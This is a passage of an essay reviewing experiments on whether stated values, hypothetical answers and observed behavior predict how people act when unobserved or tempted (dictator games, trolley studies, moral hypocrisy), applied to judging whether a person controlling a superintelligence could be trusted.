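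A value also predicts conduct better among people who care more about it. In *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022) estimated the correlation between values and behavior at different levels of value importance in a large and varied sample. People who rated a value as very important acted on it more often, and the correlation was also stronger among them than among people who thought it unimportant. This was true both for everyday acts that the researchers chose because they express values and for acts that circumstances constrain, such as how much people spend on clothing and footwear.

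This pattern gives some support to trusting a person who is unusually devoted to other people's welfare, as long as the devotion is real. But it should also apply to power. Ratings of power would then predict the pursuit of it best among the people who rate it highest, and the selection effect makes those people more likely to end up in control.

Even a strongly held value doesn't determine which acts a person thinks serve it. Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019), in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, note that links between values and conduct vary considerably across cultures and contexts. They introduce value-instantiating beliefs, a person's beliefs about which acts express a value. One mother may think kindness means letting her son choose his own career, while another thinks it means choosing for him. A controller who sincerely valued everyone's welfare could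 likewise believe in letting people choose for themselves or in choosing for them, and would give the same answers to a survey of values either way.

### Cooperation for money

Economic games avoid some of these problems because researchers see what people do with real money. Sagiv, Sverdlik and Schwarz (2011) found in *To compete or to cooperate?* that people who put benevolence and universalism ahead of power tended to cooperate more. Nezlek's students, whose points were imaginary, showed a similar but small difference on universalism and power.

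People can cooperate in a game for different reasons. *Personal values and prosocial behaviour in strategic interactions* (Lönnqvist, Verkasalo and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes value-expressive conduct from value-ambivalent conduct. Suppose a player can send $10 to a stranger, the experimenter triples the money, and the stranger decides how much to send back. The player's choice is value-ambivalent because a selfish player who expects $15 back has good reason to send the money, while a kind player who badly needs the $10 might keep it. The stranger's choice is much easier to interpret because, if the two never meet again, the stranger gains nothing by sending back $15, so the likely motive is concern for the other player or a sense of fairness.

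Stated values should therefore predict the stranger's choice better than the sender's. A controller would be in a position like the stranger's, with control over other people's welfare and no need for their cooperation afterwards. An important difference is that the stranger has only $30 to keep and cannot make the sender do anything.

### What a correlation of 0.3 says about one person

Suppose a survey score for concern about others correlates at 0.3 with actual kindness, and both follow a bell curve. People who score one standard deviation above average, higher than about 84% of people, are on average 0.3 standard deviations kinder than average. Their kindness still varies almost as much as everyone's, with a standard deviation √(1 − 0.09), or about 0.95, times that of the whole population.

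If people in a town spend an average of 10 hours a month helping others, with a standard deviation of 4, the best guess for this person is 11.2 hours. Of 100 people with the same score, 95 would fall between 3.7 and 18.7 hours. Without the survey, the best guess would be 10 hours, with a range of 2.2 to 17.8. Knowing the survey score raises the range by about an hour and barely narrows it.

| Survey score | Chance of being less kind than average | Chance of being among the least kind 5 in 100 |
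|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below average | 62% | 7.9% |
| Average | 50% | 4.2% |
| 1 standard deviation above average | 38% | 2.1% |
| 2 standard deviations above average | 26% | 0.9% |

The last column matters most for choosing a controller, because the worst outcomes would probably come from the least kind people. Someone who scores one standard deviation above average is less than half as likely as a randomly chosen person to be in that group, but 1 in 50 is still a high chance of putting such a person in charge of everyone. These figures also depend on candidates answering honestly. Anyone who knew that the job depended on the answers would have a strong reason to claim more kindness than they felt.

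Predictions about groups are much more reliable than predictions about individuals. If 1,000 people each scored one standard deviation above average, their individual differences would largely cancel out, and their average kindness would almost certainly be within 0.1 standard deviations of the expected 0.3. The same correlation can therefore be useful to a charity looking for donors but of little use to someone who has to trust one person.

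### Who reports the conduct

Even 0.3 may overstate the correlation for conduct that other people can check. Kraus, in *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior*, pooled 88 studies and found that attitudes substantially predict later conduct, but the correlations were higher when researchers relied on people's own reports. Lee and colleagues' study also used self-reported conduct. People who want to look kind, or who believe they are kind, are likely to claim both kind values and kind acts, which would produce a correlation even if the acts never happened.

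Ratings by partners and friends reduce this problem, but a husband who rates his wife's kindness has mostly seen how she behaves around him. He has little idea what she would do with a wallet she found on an empty street. Almost all the behavior he knows about also took place among people who could complain, leave or refuse.

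## Do people do what they say they would when the choice is real?

Researchers can offer some people a real choice and ask others to imagine the same one, rather than relying on what people or their partners report. Comparing the answers tests whether people as a group are as kind as they say they would be. If the same people do both, researchers can also test whether those who say they would be kindest really are. The two results can differ because everyone could fall short by the same amount, which would leave the group less kind than it said but the kindest people still the kindest.

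### Money or a stranger's pain

In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each, which they could keep or spend on protecting a stranger from electric shocks. Each participant first met the stranger, who was secretly working with the researchers, and felt a mild sample shock. In each of 20 rounds, the participant could spend up to £1. Spending the full pound cancelled that round's shock, spending less weakened it, and spending nothing led to the strongest shock. The participant then watched a video of the stranger's hand, which the researchers had recorded earlier but presented as live. At the end, a random draw multiplied the remaining money by between 1 and 10, so a participant could win up to £200.

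Another 26 people read a short description of the experiment and said whether they would spend the £20 to prevent the shocks or keep it. Based on their answers, they would have kept £1.53 on average. The people with real money kept £12.52 on average, and all 20 kept something. The difference was about two standard deviations (Cohen's *d* of 2.05), which is very large for a psychology experiment.

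FeldmanHall and colleagues had also described the task to 88 other people and asked how real choices would compare with imagined ones. Of these, 74 per cent expected people to keep less money when the choice was real, so most were wrong even about the direction of the gap.

The study was small, and the two groups differed in more than whether the choice was real. The researchers recruited the first group for a study of "economic decisions", while the second imagined taking part in a psychology experiment about shocks. The second group also included more women, though adjusting for this did not remove the difference in results. Some participants may have suspected that the shocks were fake. The researchers excluded four who said so, and the 15 who expressed the least doubt kept an average of £11.75, almost as much as the average for the whole group.

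The biggest problem with the comparison is that people who imagined the choice answered a single question, while those with real money made 20 choices on a sliding scale. The imagined average and standard deviation match what we would get if 24 of the 26 people said they would spend everything and the other two said they would keep everything. The question gave them little chance to say they would spend a bit over a third of the money, the average among participants with real money. The format probably exaggerates the gap but can't explain all of it, because 24 people said they would prevent every shock and none of the 20 with real money did.

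In a second experiment, FeldmanHall and colleagues made the imagined choice more lifelike in three steps. One group read a longer description, another worked through all 20 rounds on a computer with imaginary money, and a third did the same after meeting the stranger and feeling the sample shock. The amount people kept rose at each step, and the third group kept about as much as the people with real money. The third group had only 15 members, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

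People in the third group had nothing to gain by keeping imaginary money, so the temptation of real cash can't explain why they were so much harsher than those who read the short description. The researchers think that a bare description leaves people to fill in the details, and that the rule against harming others then dominates their thinking. Alternatively, making 20 small decisions may have let people keep a little each time without ever deciding to let someone suffer. On either explanation, a survey of values should overstate kindness even more than the short description did, since people can rate "social justice" as important without picturing a victim or what they would have to give up.

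None of this required removing external constraints. The participants had met the stranger, and the researchers could see what they chose.

### Small sums and larger ones

If personal gain makes people less kind than they say they would be, the gap between their words and conduct should shrink when there is less to gain. Economists have tested this with the dictator game, in which one person alone decides how to split money with another. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, had 1,195 UK residents divide £1 online. One group divided real money, another knew the researchers would pay only one in ten of them, and the rest divided hypothetical money. All three groups gave away about 42 per cent on average. When the money was hypothetical, gifts clustered more tightly around an equal split and slightly fewer people gave everything away.

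When Brañas-Garza and colleagues repeated the experiment with £5 and 308 people, those with real money gave £1.57 (31 per cent) and those with hypothetical money gave £2.05 (41 per cent). People with a one-in-ten chance of payment gave £2.12, close to the hypothetical group. The researchers conclude that £1 is too little for people to care about. However, the second experiment took place four years after the first and its participants were older (45 on average, compared with 32), so the size of the sum may not be the only reason the results differed. Earlier studies also disagree about small sums. *Imagine being a nice guy* (Bühren and Kundt, 2015) found differences between low-stakes and hypothetical payments.

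Many participants who divide hypothetical money may not realise that it is hypothetical. Brañas-Garza and colleagues tried three wordings on another 299 people and asked how likely it was that anyone would receive real money. When the instructions called the payments hypothetical, fewer than 30 per cent were sure that no money was involved. When the instructions said that "unfortunately" the money was not real, 70 per cent were sure. Average giving was £1.64 with the first wording and £2.03 with the second, so people claimed to be more generous when they better understood that giving cost them nothing. The published version, *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026), suggests that this confusion may be why hypothetical and real choices often look alike. If so, many experiments have understated the difference between them.

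### Choices with nothing to gain

In the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot proposed in 1967, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The person who decides gains nothing either way. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, ran a real version at Ghent University. A student entered a room with two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said that the five mice would receive a very painful shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse actually received a shock.

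Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 84 per cent pressed the button, compared with 66 per cent of 83 students who only imagined it. Selfishness can't explain this gap. Students who faced real mice were more willing to harm one to spare five. Whether that makes them better or worse than those who imagined the choice depends on whether causing harm is worse than allowing it.

The students had also judged ten imaginary dilemmas of the same kind. Their judgements predicted the imagined choice about the mice, with a correlation of about 0.21. For the real choice the correlation was only about 0.08, which could easily be due to chance. Measures of empathy and psychopathy didn't predict the real choice either. Their judgements of the imaginary dilemmas did predict how much students doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt about it.

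Critics published four responses, and two of the researchers answered them in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (Bostyn and Roets, 2019). Evans and Brandt pointed out that a clear correlation in one group and an unclear one in the other do not prove that the correlations differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets accepted this, but replied that the study was too small for that test. They calculated that a weaker link with real choices was about 1.5 times as credible as no difference, which is very little evidence for a weaker link.

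Plunkett and Greene combined the students' ratings of acting and of not acting into one score and found a borderline link with the real choice. Bostyn and Roets consider this score flawed because it treats two separate preferences as opposite ends of one scale. Plunkett and Greene also argued that trolley problems are for studying how people think, not for predicting what each person will do. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) defended hypothetical dilemmas too, partly because most people never face such decisions but do judge others who face them. Bostyn and Roets largely agreed that the dilemmas are useful even if they don't predict conduct.

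Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, doubted that the students believed the shocks were real. On average, the students put the chance that no shock would come at 55 per cent, although only 12 were certain that none would. Bostyn and colleagues got the same results when they left out the most sceptical students.

Colman and colleagues had also found the opposite gap in their own experiment. Participants could save five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal by making one other child lose a meal instead. Among British participants, 91 per cent said they would do this and 80 per cent did. Among Chinese participants, 73 per cent said they would and 49 per cent did. Bostyn and Roets replied that the children were on another continent, that the consequences were weeks away and that the meals were a gift from the experiment. Any of these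 differences might explain the reversal, but nobody could have predicted the direction of either gap just by assuming that people are worse than they say.

Bostyn and his colleagues later replaced the mice with people. In *Beyond Hypotheticals*, 438 participants chose between letting two people receive a real shock, painful but safe, and giving it to a third person instead. The participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier did predict their choices. The newest version, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, covers 794 participants in two studies and calls the prediction moderate, while Bostyn describes the connection as "very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. A weak link would also fit the mouse result, because a study of 192 people will usually miss a correlation of 0.1.

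After watching the shocks, the participants faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain equally. Bostyn writes that the first decision did not help predict the second. So even a real choice can be a poor guide to the next one if something relevant has changed in between. Some participants also gave reasons that no trolley problem had covered, such as that two people suffering together at least had each other.

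Hypothetical answers can also predict choices years later. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) asked 301 people who had answered imaginary trolley problems four to five years earlier to decide which of several strangers would lose a $1 bonus. Their own dollar was safe. Their old answers significantly predicted their new choices. People with high scores for psychopathy, narcissism and similar traits were no more likely than others to destroy bonuses needlessly. Such traits might matter more when the chooser has something to gain, as a person seeking power would.

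### The rigged coin

Unlike the students with the mice, people who stand to gain from being unfair have a motive to disguise it. Moral hypocrisy is wanting to appear moral, to others or to oneself, while avoiding the sacrifices that being moral requires. The psychologist Daniel Batson studied it by asking people to assign two tasks, one to themselves and one to a stranger. One task offered a chance to win a raffle, and the other was dull, with no reward. The stranger would never know that anyone had chosen. Batson, Kobrynowicz and colleagues (1997), in *In a Very Different Voice*, found that 16 of 20 participants took the better task, although only one called this moral. Sie (2015) reports in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* that those who took it rated the morality of their choice at 4.4 out of 9 on average, and those who gave it away at 8.4.

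In the next experiment, the researchers told participants that earlier volunteers had thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance, and gave them a coin. Ten of the 20 tossed it, and nine of those ten took the better task. A fair coin would produce nine or more wins out of ten about 1 per cent of the time. Sie reports that people who took the better task after a toss rated their choice at 7.11, compared with 3.56 for those who took it without tossing the coin.

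When participants knew the stranger would learn how they had decided, 80 per cent tossed the coin, but just as many as before ended up with the better task. When poor performance could lead to electric shocks, only 30 per cent tossed it, and all of them kept the safer task for themselves.

Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy: Appearing Moral to Oneself Without Being So*, tested two ways in which people might deceive themselves. They might misremember which side of the coin meant which task, or they might avoid comparing what they were doing with what they thought right. Labelling the sides of the coin did not make the results fair, which counts against the first explanation. When people tossed the coin in front of a mirror, about half got the better task, as expected from a fair toss. But when the researchers had not mentioned fairness beforehand, the mirror made people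 less fair, and several said that the most moral choice was to take the better task themselves.

In the formula from the first section, an excuse reduces the loss of self-image. Suppose the better task is worth 10 to a participant, leaving aside her concern for the stranger. If she took the task without tossing a coin, she would lose 12 in self-image, for a total of −2. An honest toss gives her an even chance of the task and no loss of self-image, so it is worth 5. A rigged toss guarantees her the task, and she loses only 4 because she did toss the coin. It is worth 6, so she cheats. If a mirror raises the loss from cheating to 8, the rigged toss is worth only 2, and she tosses honestly.

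In *Social Observation and Moral Hypocrisy*, Defever (2016) repeated Batson's design with 161 students and found the same hypocritical pattern of rigged tosses, but mirrors did not change what people did. Batson's groups were small, so the original mirror result may have been due to chance.

Lönnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz (2014), in *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?*, turned the task into a dictator game. According to a summary by CREED (2013), an Amsterdam centre for experimental economics, 26 of 64 participants let a coin decide who got the money, and all 26 reported the result that favoured them. With honest tosses, the chance of that is about 1 in 67 million. When participants could not rig the toss, only 4 of 32 chose it. Most people who choose a coin only when they can rig it probably know what they are doing, so they may be trying to fool others more than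 themselves.

CREED also links integrity to Schwartz's values. People who rated universalism and benevolence highly tended to behave with more integrity, while those who used the coin to hide their selfishness tended to rate conformity highly. This supports the earlier suspicion that valuing conformity does little to restrain people who have nothing to fear from others.

Sie, a philosopher, questions whether taking the better task is wrong. Someone who finds a bracelet in the street has no duty to toss a coin for it with the next person to come along, and Batson's participants may have been in a similar position. She argues that people endorsed the equal-chance rule partly because the researchers presented it as the moral one. This is a fair objection to calling everyone who took the task immoral, though it doesn't excuse people who rigged a toss. It also suggests another reason people may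 not act on values they state in surveys, which is that they may agree with a principle because of how a researcher presents it.

### When the gap appears

The clearest cases of people being less kind than they said they would be involved personal gain. The dictator games showed no gap in average giving at £1 and a gap of about ten percentage points at £5, and the gap was very large when people could win up to £200. These experiments differed in many other ways, so the trend is suggestive at best. But it is worrying for anyone who wants to infer a controller's conduct from stated values, because a controller could gain more than anyone in history.

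In the experiment with shocks, people who rehearsed the choice in detail, without real money, behaved on average like a different group who faced the real choice. This suggests that a detailed rehearsal would test character better than a questionnaire. A committee choosing someone for a powerful post could have candidates work through specific decisions, including who would be affected and what the candidate could gain. But the rehearsal matched only a group average, so it may not identify which candidates are kind, and candidates would know that the committee was watching. Nobody has controlled a superintelligence, so nobody could describe the experience in realistic detail for a rehearsal.

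The coin experiments suggest that people are also less fair than they claim when they have an excuse, such as a toss they can rig. Caviola and Faulmüller (2014) argue in *Moral hypocrisy in economic games* that much apparent generosity towards strangers comes from wanting to look fair, since people give less when they can avoid looking unfair. Someone with unchecked authority could have better excuses than a coin toss, because subordinates can supply justifications and nobody can safely dispute them.

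## How generous are people when nobody can see them?

In most of the experiments so far, a researcher could see what people chose. To study how much generosity depends on being seen, economists usually start with the dictator game, where the recipient has to accept whatever the dictator gives. In the related ultimatum game, the recipient can refuse the offer, leaving both players with nothing, so even a selfish player has reason to offer a decent share. Players in the usual dictator game never learn each other's identity, so a dictator who cared only about money would keep all of it.

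Most people in dictator games give something. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled many of these experiments and found that the average gift was about 28 per cent of the money. Over a third of dictators gave nothing, so the others must have given more than 40 per cent on average, which is not far from an equal split. But in most dictator games the experimenter knows who gave what.

### Hiding the choice from the experimenter

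Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, suspected that many dictators were generous because the experimenter could see their choices. A student might hope to be invited to another paid experiment, or might not want to look greedy in front of a professor. To remove these motives, they devised a double-blind procedure in which not even the experimenter can tell who chose what.

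In each session, 15 people sat in one room and 14 in another. One person from the first room acted as monitor and gave each of the other 14, the dictators, a plain envelope. Twelve of the envelopes contained ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, and two contained 20 blank slips. Each dictator opened the envelope inside a large cardboard box, left ten pieces of paper in it, in any mix of bills and slips, and pocketed the rest, so all the sealed envelopes felt equally thick. The monitor took them to the other room and gave one to each person there. Someone who received ten blank slips could not conclude that a dictator had kept the money, because the envelope might never have contained any.

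In the double-blind version of the dictator game, about two-thirds of the 36 dictators gave nothing, and 84 per cent gave either nothing or $1. Two split the money equally and one gave away $9. Koch and Normann (2006) report in *Giving in Dictator Games* that 70 per cent of dictators gave something in a well-known experiment without this secrecy, and the average gift was 24 per cent of the money. In the double-blind version, 36 per cent gave something and the average was 9 per cent. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that generosity in these games comes mainly from concern about what others might think, and they predicted that truly anonymous gifts would be rare.

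This conclusion calls for caution. The Experimental Economics Center (2006) reports the researchers' own caveats, including that a few dictators still sent considerable sums and that all the participants were undergraduates at one university, which may have shaped their behaviour. The procedure also changed more than visibility. Elaborate secrecy may suggest to people that the researchers expect them to keep the money, and some dictators may have doubted that anyone was in the other room.

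Koch and Normann repeated the double-blind procedure in Britain and asked why anyone still gave. A recipient who knows the rules can tell that somebody was mean, even without knowing who, and dictators might give to avoid that judgement. To test this, Koch and Normann posted the gifts to people picked at random from phone directories. Half the recipients also received the instructions for the game. The others found only money in an envelope and did not know there had been an experiment.

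In Koch and Normann's experiment, dictators gave almost as much when recipients would never learn about the game. Of the 36 dictators whose recipients would learn about it, 42 per cent gave something, and the average gift was 10.3 per cent of the money. When recipients would know nothing, 36 per cent gave something and the average was 9.4 per cent. Groups of 36 are too small to rule out a modest difference. But if we add Hoffman and colleagues' double-blind dictators, 41 of 108 people gave money away when nobody could have known that they had kept it. Koch and Normann discuss their experiment in terms of the ring of Gyges, and Glaucon's prediction that people act selfishly when unseen was wrong about more than a third of these people. They were moved by some internal constraint, such as concern for the recipient, guilt, or the wish to think well of themselves.

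### A demanding test of kindness

The dictators who gave nothing may still have cared about other people. In the formula from the first section, *w* is the weight a person puts on other people's welfare. Each dollar the dictator gives away brings the recipient exactly one dollar. If we ignore self-image and assume that a dollar is worth the same to both of them, giving is worthwhile only if *w* is above 1.

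Suppose Maria puts a weight of 0.9 on a stranger's welfare and Tom puts a weight of 0.1 on it. In the standard game, both keep all $10. If the experimenter quadrupled every gift, Maria would give, because each $1 would bring the recipient $4, which she would value at $3.60. Tom would value it at only 40 cents and still keep everything. The standard game therefore doesn't distinguish between them, although they would make very different rulers. Both would relieve a famine if it took little sacrifice, but only Maria would do so if the sacrifice were considerable.

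The same arithmetic makes the gifts puzzling, because few people care more about an unknown student than about themselves. Most dictators who gave probably had a motive besides concern for the recipient, such as a rule about fairness or a wish not to feel greedy. If so, the amount they gave should depend on what it takes to feel decent in a particular situation.

### Earned money and the option to take

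In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) varied how much dictators could take from the recipient. He gave each player $5 and the dictator another $5. In the basic game, dictators could give away any part of the extra $5. In two other versions, they could also take up to $1 or up to $5 from the recipient. In a final version, they could take up to $5, but both players had first earned their money by sorting mail for a charity for half an hour.

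| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Gave something | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

When dictators could also take $1, the proportion who gave something fell by half, even though the new option gives someone who would rather give $2 than nothing no obvious reason to change her mind. List's explanation is that people infer from the available options which norm applies. In the basic game, keeping the whole $5 is the most selfish choice possible, and the experimenter has just handed over the money and asked whether the dictator would like to share it. When taking is also possible, a dictator can give nothing and still feel moderate.

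Engel found no significant effect of the option to take. Zhang and Ortmann checked his analysis in 2014 and confirmed most of it, but they concluded that he had coded this option wrongly and that it does reduce giving substantially.

Unchecked authority also gives a person worse options, which can make a merely bad act look restrained. A ruler who could confiscate every farm in a province may feel generous for taking only a third.

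List also suggests that taking may feel equally bad whatever the amount. Someone for whom taking feels as bad as losing $3 would leave $1 alone but take $5. List found that nearly twice as many people took $5 when the limit was $5 as took $1 when the limit was $1. If this restraint does not grow with the amount, it would be almost useless against the temptations of a controller. But some dictators took less than they could, and the average amount taken was about half of the $5 available.

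In the mail-sorting version, where both players had worked for their money, only 13 of 47 dictators took any from the other player, and 66 per cent neither gave nor took. But earning the money almost eliminated gifts. In *Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002), dictators divided money they had earned, with complete anonymity, and 95 per cent kept all of it. *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* (Buchanan, McMahon and colleagues) reports a figure of 97 per cent when the stakes were also high. These last two results come very close to Glaucon's prediction, except that the dictators could only withhold money, not take anyone else's.

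Keeping one's own earnings is also consistent with a common idea of fairness. Buchanan and colleagues cite an experiment in which dictators gave nothing when they had earned the money, but significant amounts when the recipient had earned it. People seem to follow a rule about who deserves the money, whether that benefits them or the recipient.

It takes very little to make people feel deserving, however. Hoffman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which pairs bargained face to face over $14. One player, chosen at random, could insist on taking $12, but all 12 pairs split the money equally. When players won that position in a contest and the instructions described it as earned, only 4 of 22 pairs split equally, and the winners took $12.52 on average. In one of Hoffman and colleagues' own dictator games, a ten-question quiz on current events decided who would set the price in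 a sale, which amounted to dividing $10. No quiz winner offered an equal split, and only 4 per cent offered $4. Someone who had built a company or seized a country would feel far more strongly that they had earned the result.

### People who do not know they are in an experiment

Even in double-blind dictator games, players know that researchers will study the total. To remove that awareness, Winking and Mizer (2013) gave people in Las Vegas a windfall near a stranger, without telling them that it was an experiment. According to the abstract reprinted in *Kurzban*, a Decision Science News blog post about the study, nobody gave the stranger anything. Winking and Mizer infer that ordinary experiments may greatly overstate how often people are generous.

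Two readers objected in comments on the post. One pointed out that laboratory instructions introduce the other person and the possibility of sharing, whereas nothing in Las Vegas did. The other noted that sharing would have meant walking up to someone who had been on the phone, explaining the windfall and handing over money, which would be embarrassing and might arouse suspicion. Both objections are convincing as criticisms of the comparison with the laboratory, but the study still shows how rarely people share a windfall when nobody suggests it.

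Stoop (2012), in *From the Lab to the Field*, got a very different result in the Dutch city of Tilburg. He put transparent envelopes into 40 mailboxes, as if the post office had misdelivered them. Each contained two €5 notes and a card thanking a volunteer at the local university, with the volunteer's address and a postmark. People could keep the cash, repost the envelope, or deliver it by hand. Twenty envelopes came back with money in them, eleven by hand and nine by post.

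Stoop ran three other versions in which people knew they were taking part in a study. They had to post or deliver the same kind of envelope, and nobody could link an envelope to a participant. In a laboratory, 23 of 40 students and 17 of 40 townspeople returned money, as did 16 of 40 people who read the instructions at home. None of the differences was significant, but Stoop calculates that detecting a gap of five percentage points would have taken 1,296 people in each group. The experiment therefore rules out only a large effect of knowing that one is in a study.

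Ownership of the money probably explains most of the contrast between the two cities. In Las Vegas, people believed the windfall was theirs, while in Tilburg the money was in a letter addressed to someone else. Returning a letter is also a familiar act with a well-known norm, and anyone who kept the cash knew exactly who had lost it and how much. People in both cities believed they were unobserved, so the difference must come from norms they followed in private.

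If those norms survived in a controller, respect for other people's property would protect people more dependably than a wish to share, but only as long as the controller still regarded the property as theirs. Even in Tilburg, about half of the envelopes did not come back. The post office lost only about 1 per cent of the envelopes in Stoop's tests, so lost mail probably explains few of the missing ones, though some people may have forgotten or not bothered to return them.

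Buchanan and colleagues instead made dictators more visible. They approached 431 people in a Californian shopping mall, and 76 agreed to take part. An experimenter showed each dictator $20 and pointed out a stranger about 12 metres away who would receive whatever the dictator gave. Dictators gave 61 per cent on average, compared with 26 per cent in the laboratory games used as a baseline. The average was 41 per cent when the experimenters filmed the dictators, with permission to publish the video, and 59 per cent when friends also watched on a live screen. So the camera did not make people more generous, and the large difference from the laboratory games came from moving to a mall, where the dictator answered an experimenter face to face and could see the person who would benefit. The people who agreed to take part may also have been unusually obliging.

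### How much observation matters across studies

Hoffman and colleagues' experiment is famous partly because its effect was so large. *Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) pooled 134 effects from 117 papers, with 788,164 participants, on many kinds of helpful conduct, including sharing money, donating blood, volunteering and voting. People were more helpful when others could observe them, but the average correlation was only 0.14. If the observed and unobserved groups are the same size, this is a Cohen's *d* of about 0.28, so about 39 in 100 observed people would be less generous than the average unobserved person. On the same assumption, the fall from 70 to 36 per cent of dictators giving something would be a correlation of about 0.34.

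The average probably understates the influence of real observers, because over a third of the effects came from studies with no observer, only something to make people feel watched, such as a picture of a pair of eyes.

| Who was watching | Average correlation | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, but people may have felt watched | 0.10 | 49 |
| Other participants | 0.15 | 45 |
| The experimenter | 0.20 | 12 |
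| Onlookers with no other role | 0.35 | 12 |

In one study, the onlookers stood directly behind the participants. Only the difference between onlookers and the first two rows was statistically significant, and the last two rows include few studies. Observation had about the same effect in double-blind studies (0.18) as in single-blind ones (0.13), where the experimenter could see who chose what. Koch and Normann cite a 1998 experiment in which hiding choices from the experimenter made no significant difference. Hoffman and colleagues' result therefore seems near the upper end of the effect that secrecy from the experimenter can have.

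The effect of being observed varied widely between studies. Bradley and colleagues estimate that the true correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.18. If the correlations follow a bell curve around the average, being observed makes people less generous in about a fifth of settings. Bradley and colleagues cite studies that found such a decrease, including two field experiments on Muslim charitable giving in Morocco.

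The effect of being observed was more than twice as large when people interacted repeatedly (0.27) as when they chose once (0.11). It was also larger when the choice could affect how other participants treated them afterwards (0.25) than when it could not (0.12). This fits the theory that people are generous in public partly to earn a reputation that will benefit them later. A controller would have little need for that benefit, so the generosity that depends on it would be the most likely to disappear. Such generosity was a small part of the total in these studies, but about 80 per cent of them took place in Western industrialised countries, and few of the comparison groups can have been completely unobserved.

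### Larger sums

Almost all these games involve $20 or less. In *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?*, Dwyer, Dunn and colleagues studied 200 people who each received $10,000 from a pair of wealthy donors, with almost no conditions. The participants lived in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya, Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. On average, they spent over $6,400 on purchases that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 donated to charity.

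These figures are weaker evidence against Glaucon than they look, because spending on family or friends can count as benefiting others. About $4,700 of the $6,400 went on things other than charity. In Schwartz's terms, spending on people close to the giver expresses benevolence, while donations to charity come closer to universalism. The donations made up about 17 per cent of all the money participants received, which is less than the average gift in an ordinary dictator game.

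The researchers asked half the participants to share their spending decisions on Twitter and the other half to keep them private. They had expected publicity to increase generosity, but the two groups spent similar amounts on others. This suggests that the desire for a good public reputation was not the main motive for giving. However, the researchers still learned how the private group spent the money. The participants were also Twitter users who had joined a study, not a random sample of any country, and they had just benefited from a stranger's generosity, which may have made them more generous. Nobody had earned the $10,000, and the experiments on earned money suggest that this matters a great deal.

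*Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* (2021) describes an experiment in which 516 people decided what fraction of a lottery prize they would donate to charity if they won. The prize was 5, 100 or 1,000 euros, and 1,000 euros was about a month's salary for people their age. As the prize grew, people promised more money but a smaller share of the prize, though they still promised about 20 per cent of the largest one.

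The share who promised exactly half stayed about the same, while promises of the whole prize, the most common choice in many charity experiments, disappeared. People may readily give away €5 to feel good but be unwilling to give away €1,000 for the same feeling. Those who promised half may have been following a rule that did not depend on the sum. Because participants made their promises before the draw, they were giving up money they would probably never receive, which may have made them more generous than winners with cash in hand.

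Nobody knows whether the share people give would keep falling at stakes above a month's salary, and a controller's wealth would be many orders of magnitude larger than that. A controller that rich would also have little left to buy, so giving would barely reduce their comfort. None of these experiments could reproduce that situation.

### Avoiding the facts

Some people behave decently when they know the facts, but would rather not know them. In several experiments, dictators have also paid a small fee to leave the game with most of the money, on condition that the recipient never hears about it. A dictator who did not mind the recipient knowing would keep more by staying in the game and giving nothing.

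Winking (2014), in *Anonymity versus Privacy in the Dictator Game*, looked for the same behaviour without mentioning an exit. He analysed the choices of 383 people who each divided $1 on an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the standard version, the recipient always learned what an anonymous dictator had given, and 49 per cent gave nothing. In another version, the recipient learned about the game only if the dictator gave nothing, and any gift arrived as an unexplained bonus. In that version, only 34 per cent gave nothing, and 16 per cent gave exactly 5 cents, the smallest possible gift, compared with 5 per cent in the standard version. Some people evidently paid 5 cents to keep a stranger who would never know their name from learning that they had been selfish.

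Dictators gave an average of 13.5 cents when the recipient would never learn of the game, no matter how much they gave, and 19.3 cents in the standard version. That difference could be due to chance. Winking concludes that selfish people feel some shame when their choice is revealed, but that removing the shame has little or no effect on how much people give. His result agrees with Koch and Normann's.

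Dictators can also avoid learning how their choice affects the recipient. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang gave dictators a choice between $6 for themselves with $1 for the recipient, and $5 for each. When dictators knew all the payoffs, 74 per cent chose the equal split. In another version, they knew their own payoffs but not the recipient's. The recipient's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, in which case the $6 option was better for both. Dictators could find out for free by clicking a button, but about 44 per cent did not. When the payoffs were in fact the same as before, only 38 per cent chose the equal split.

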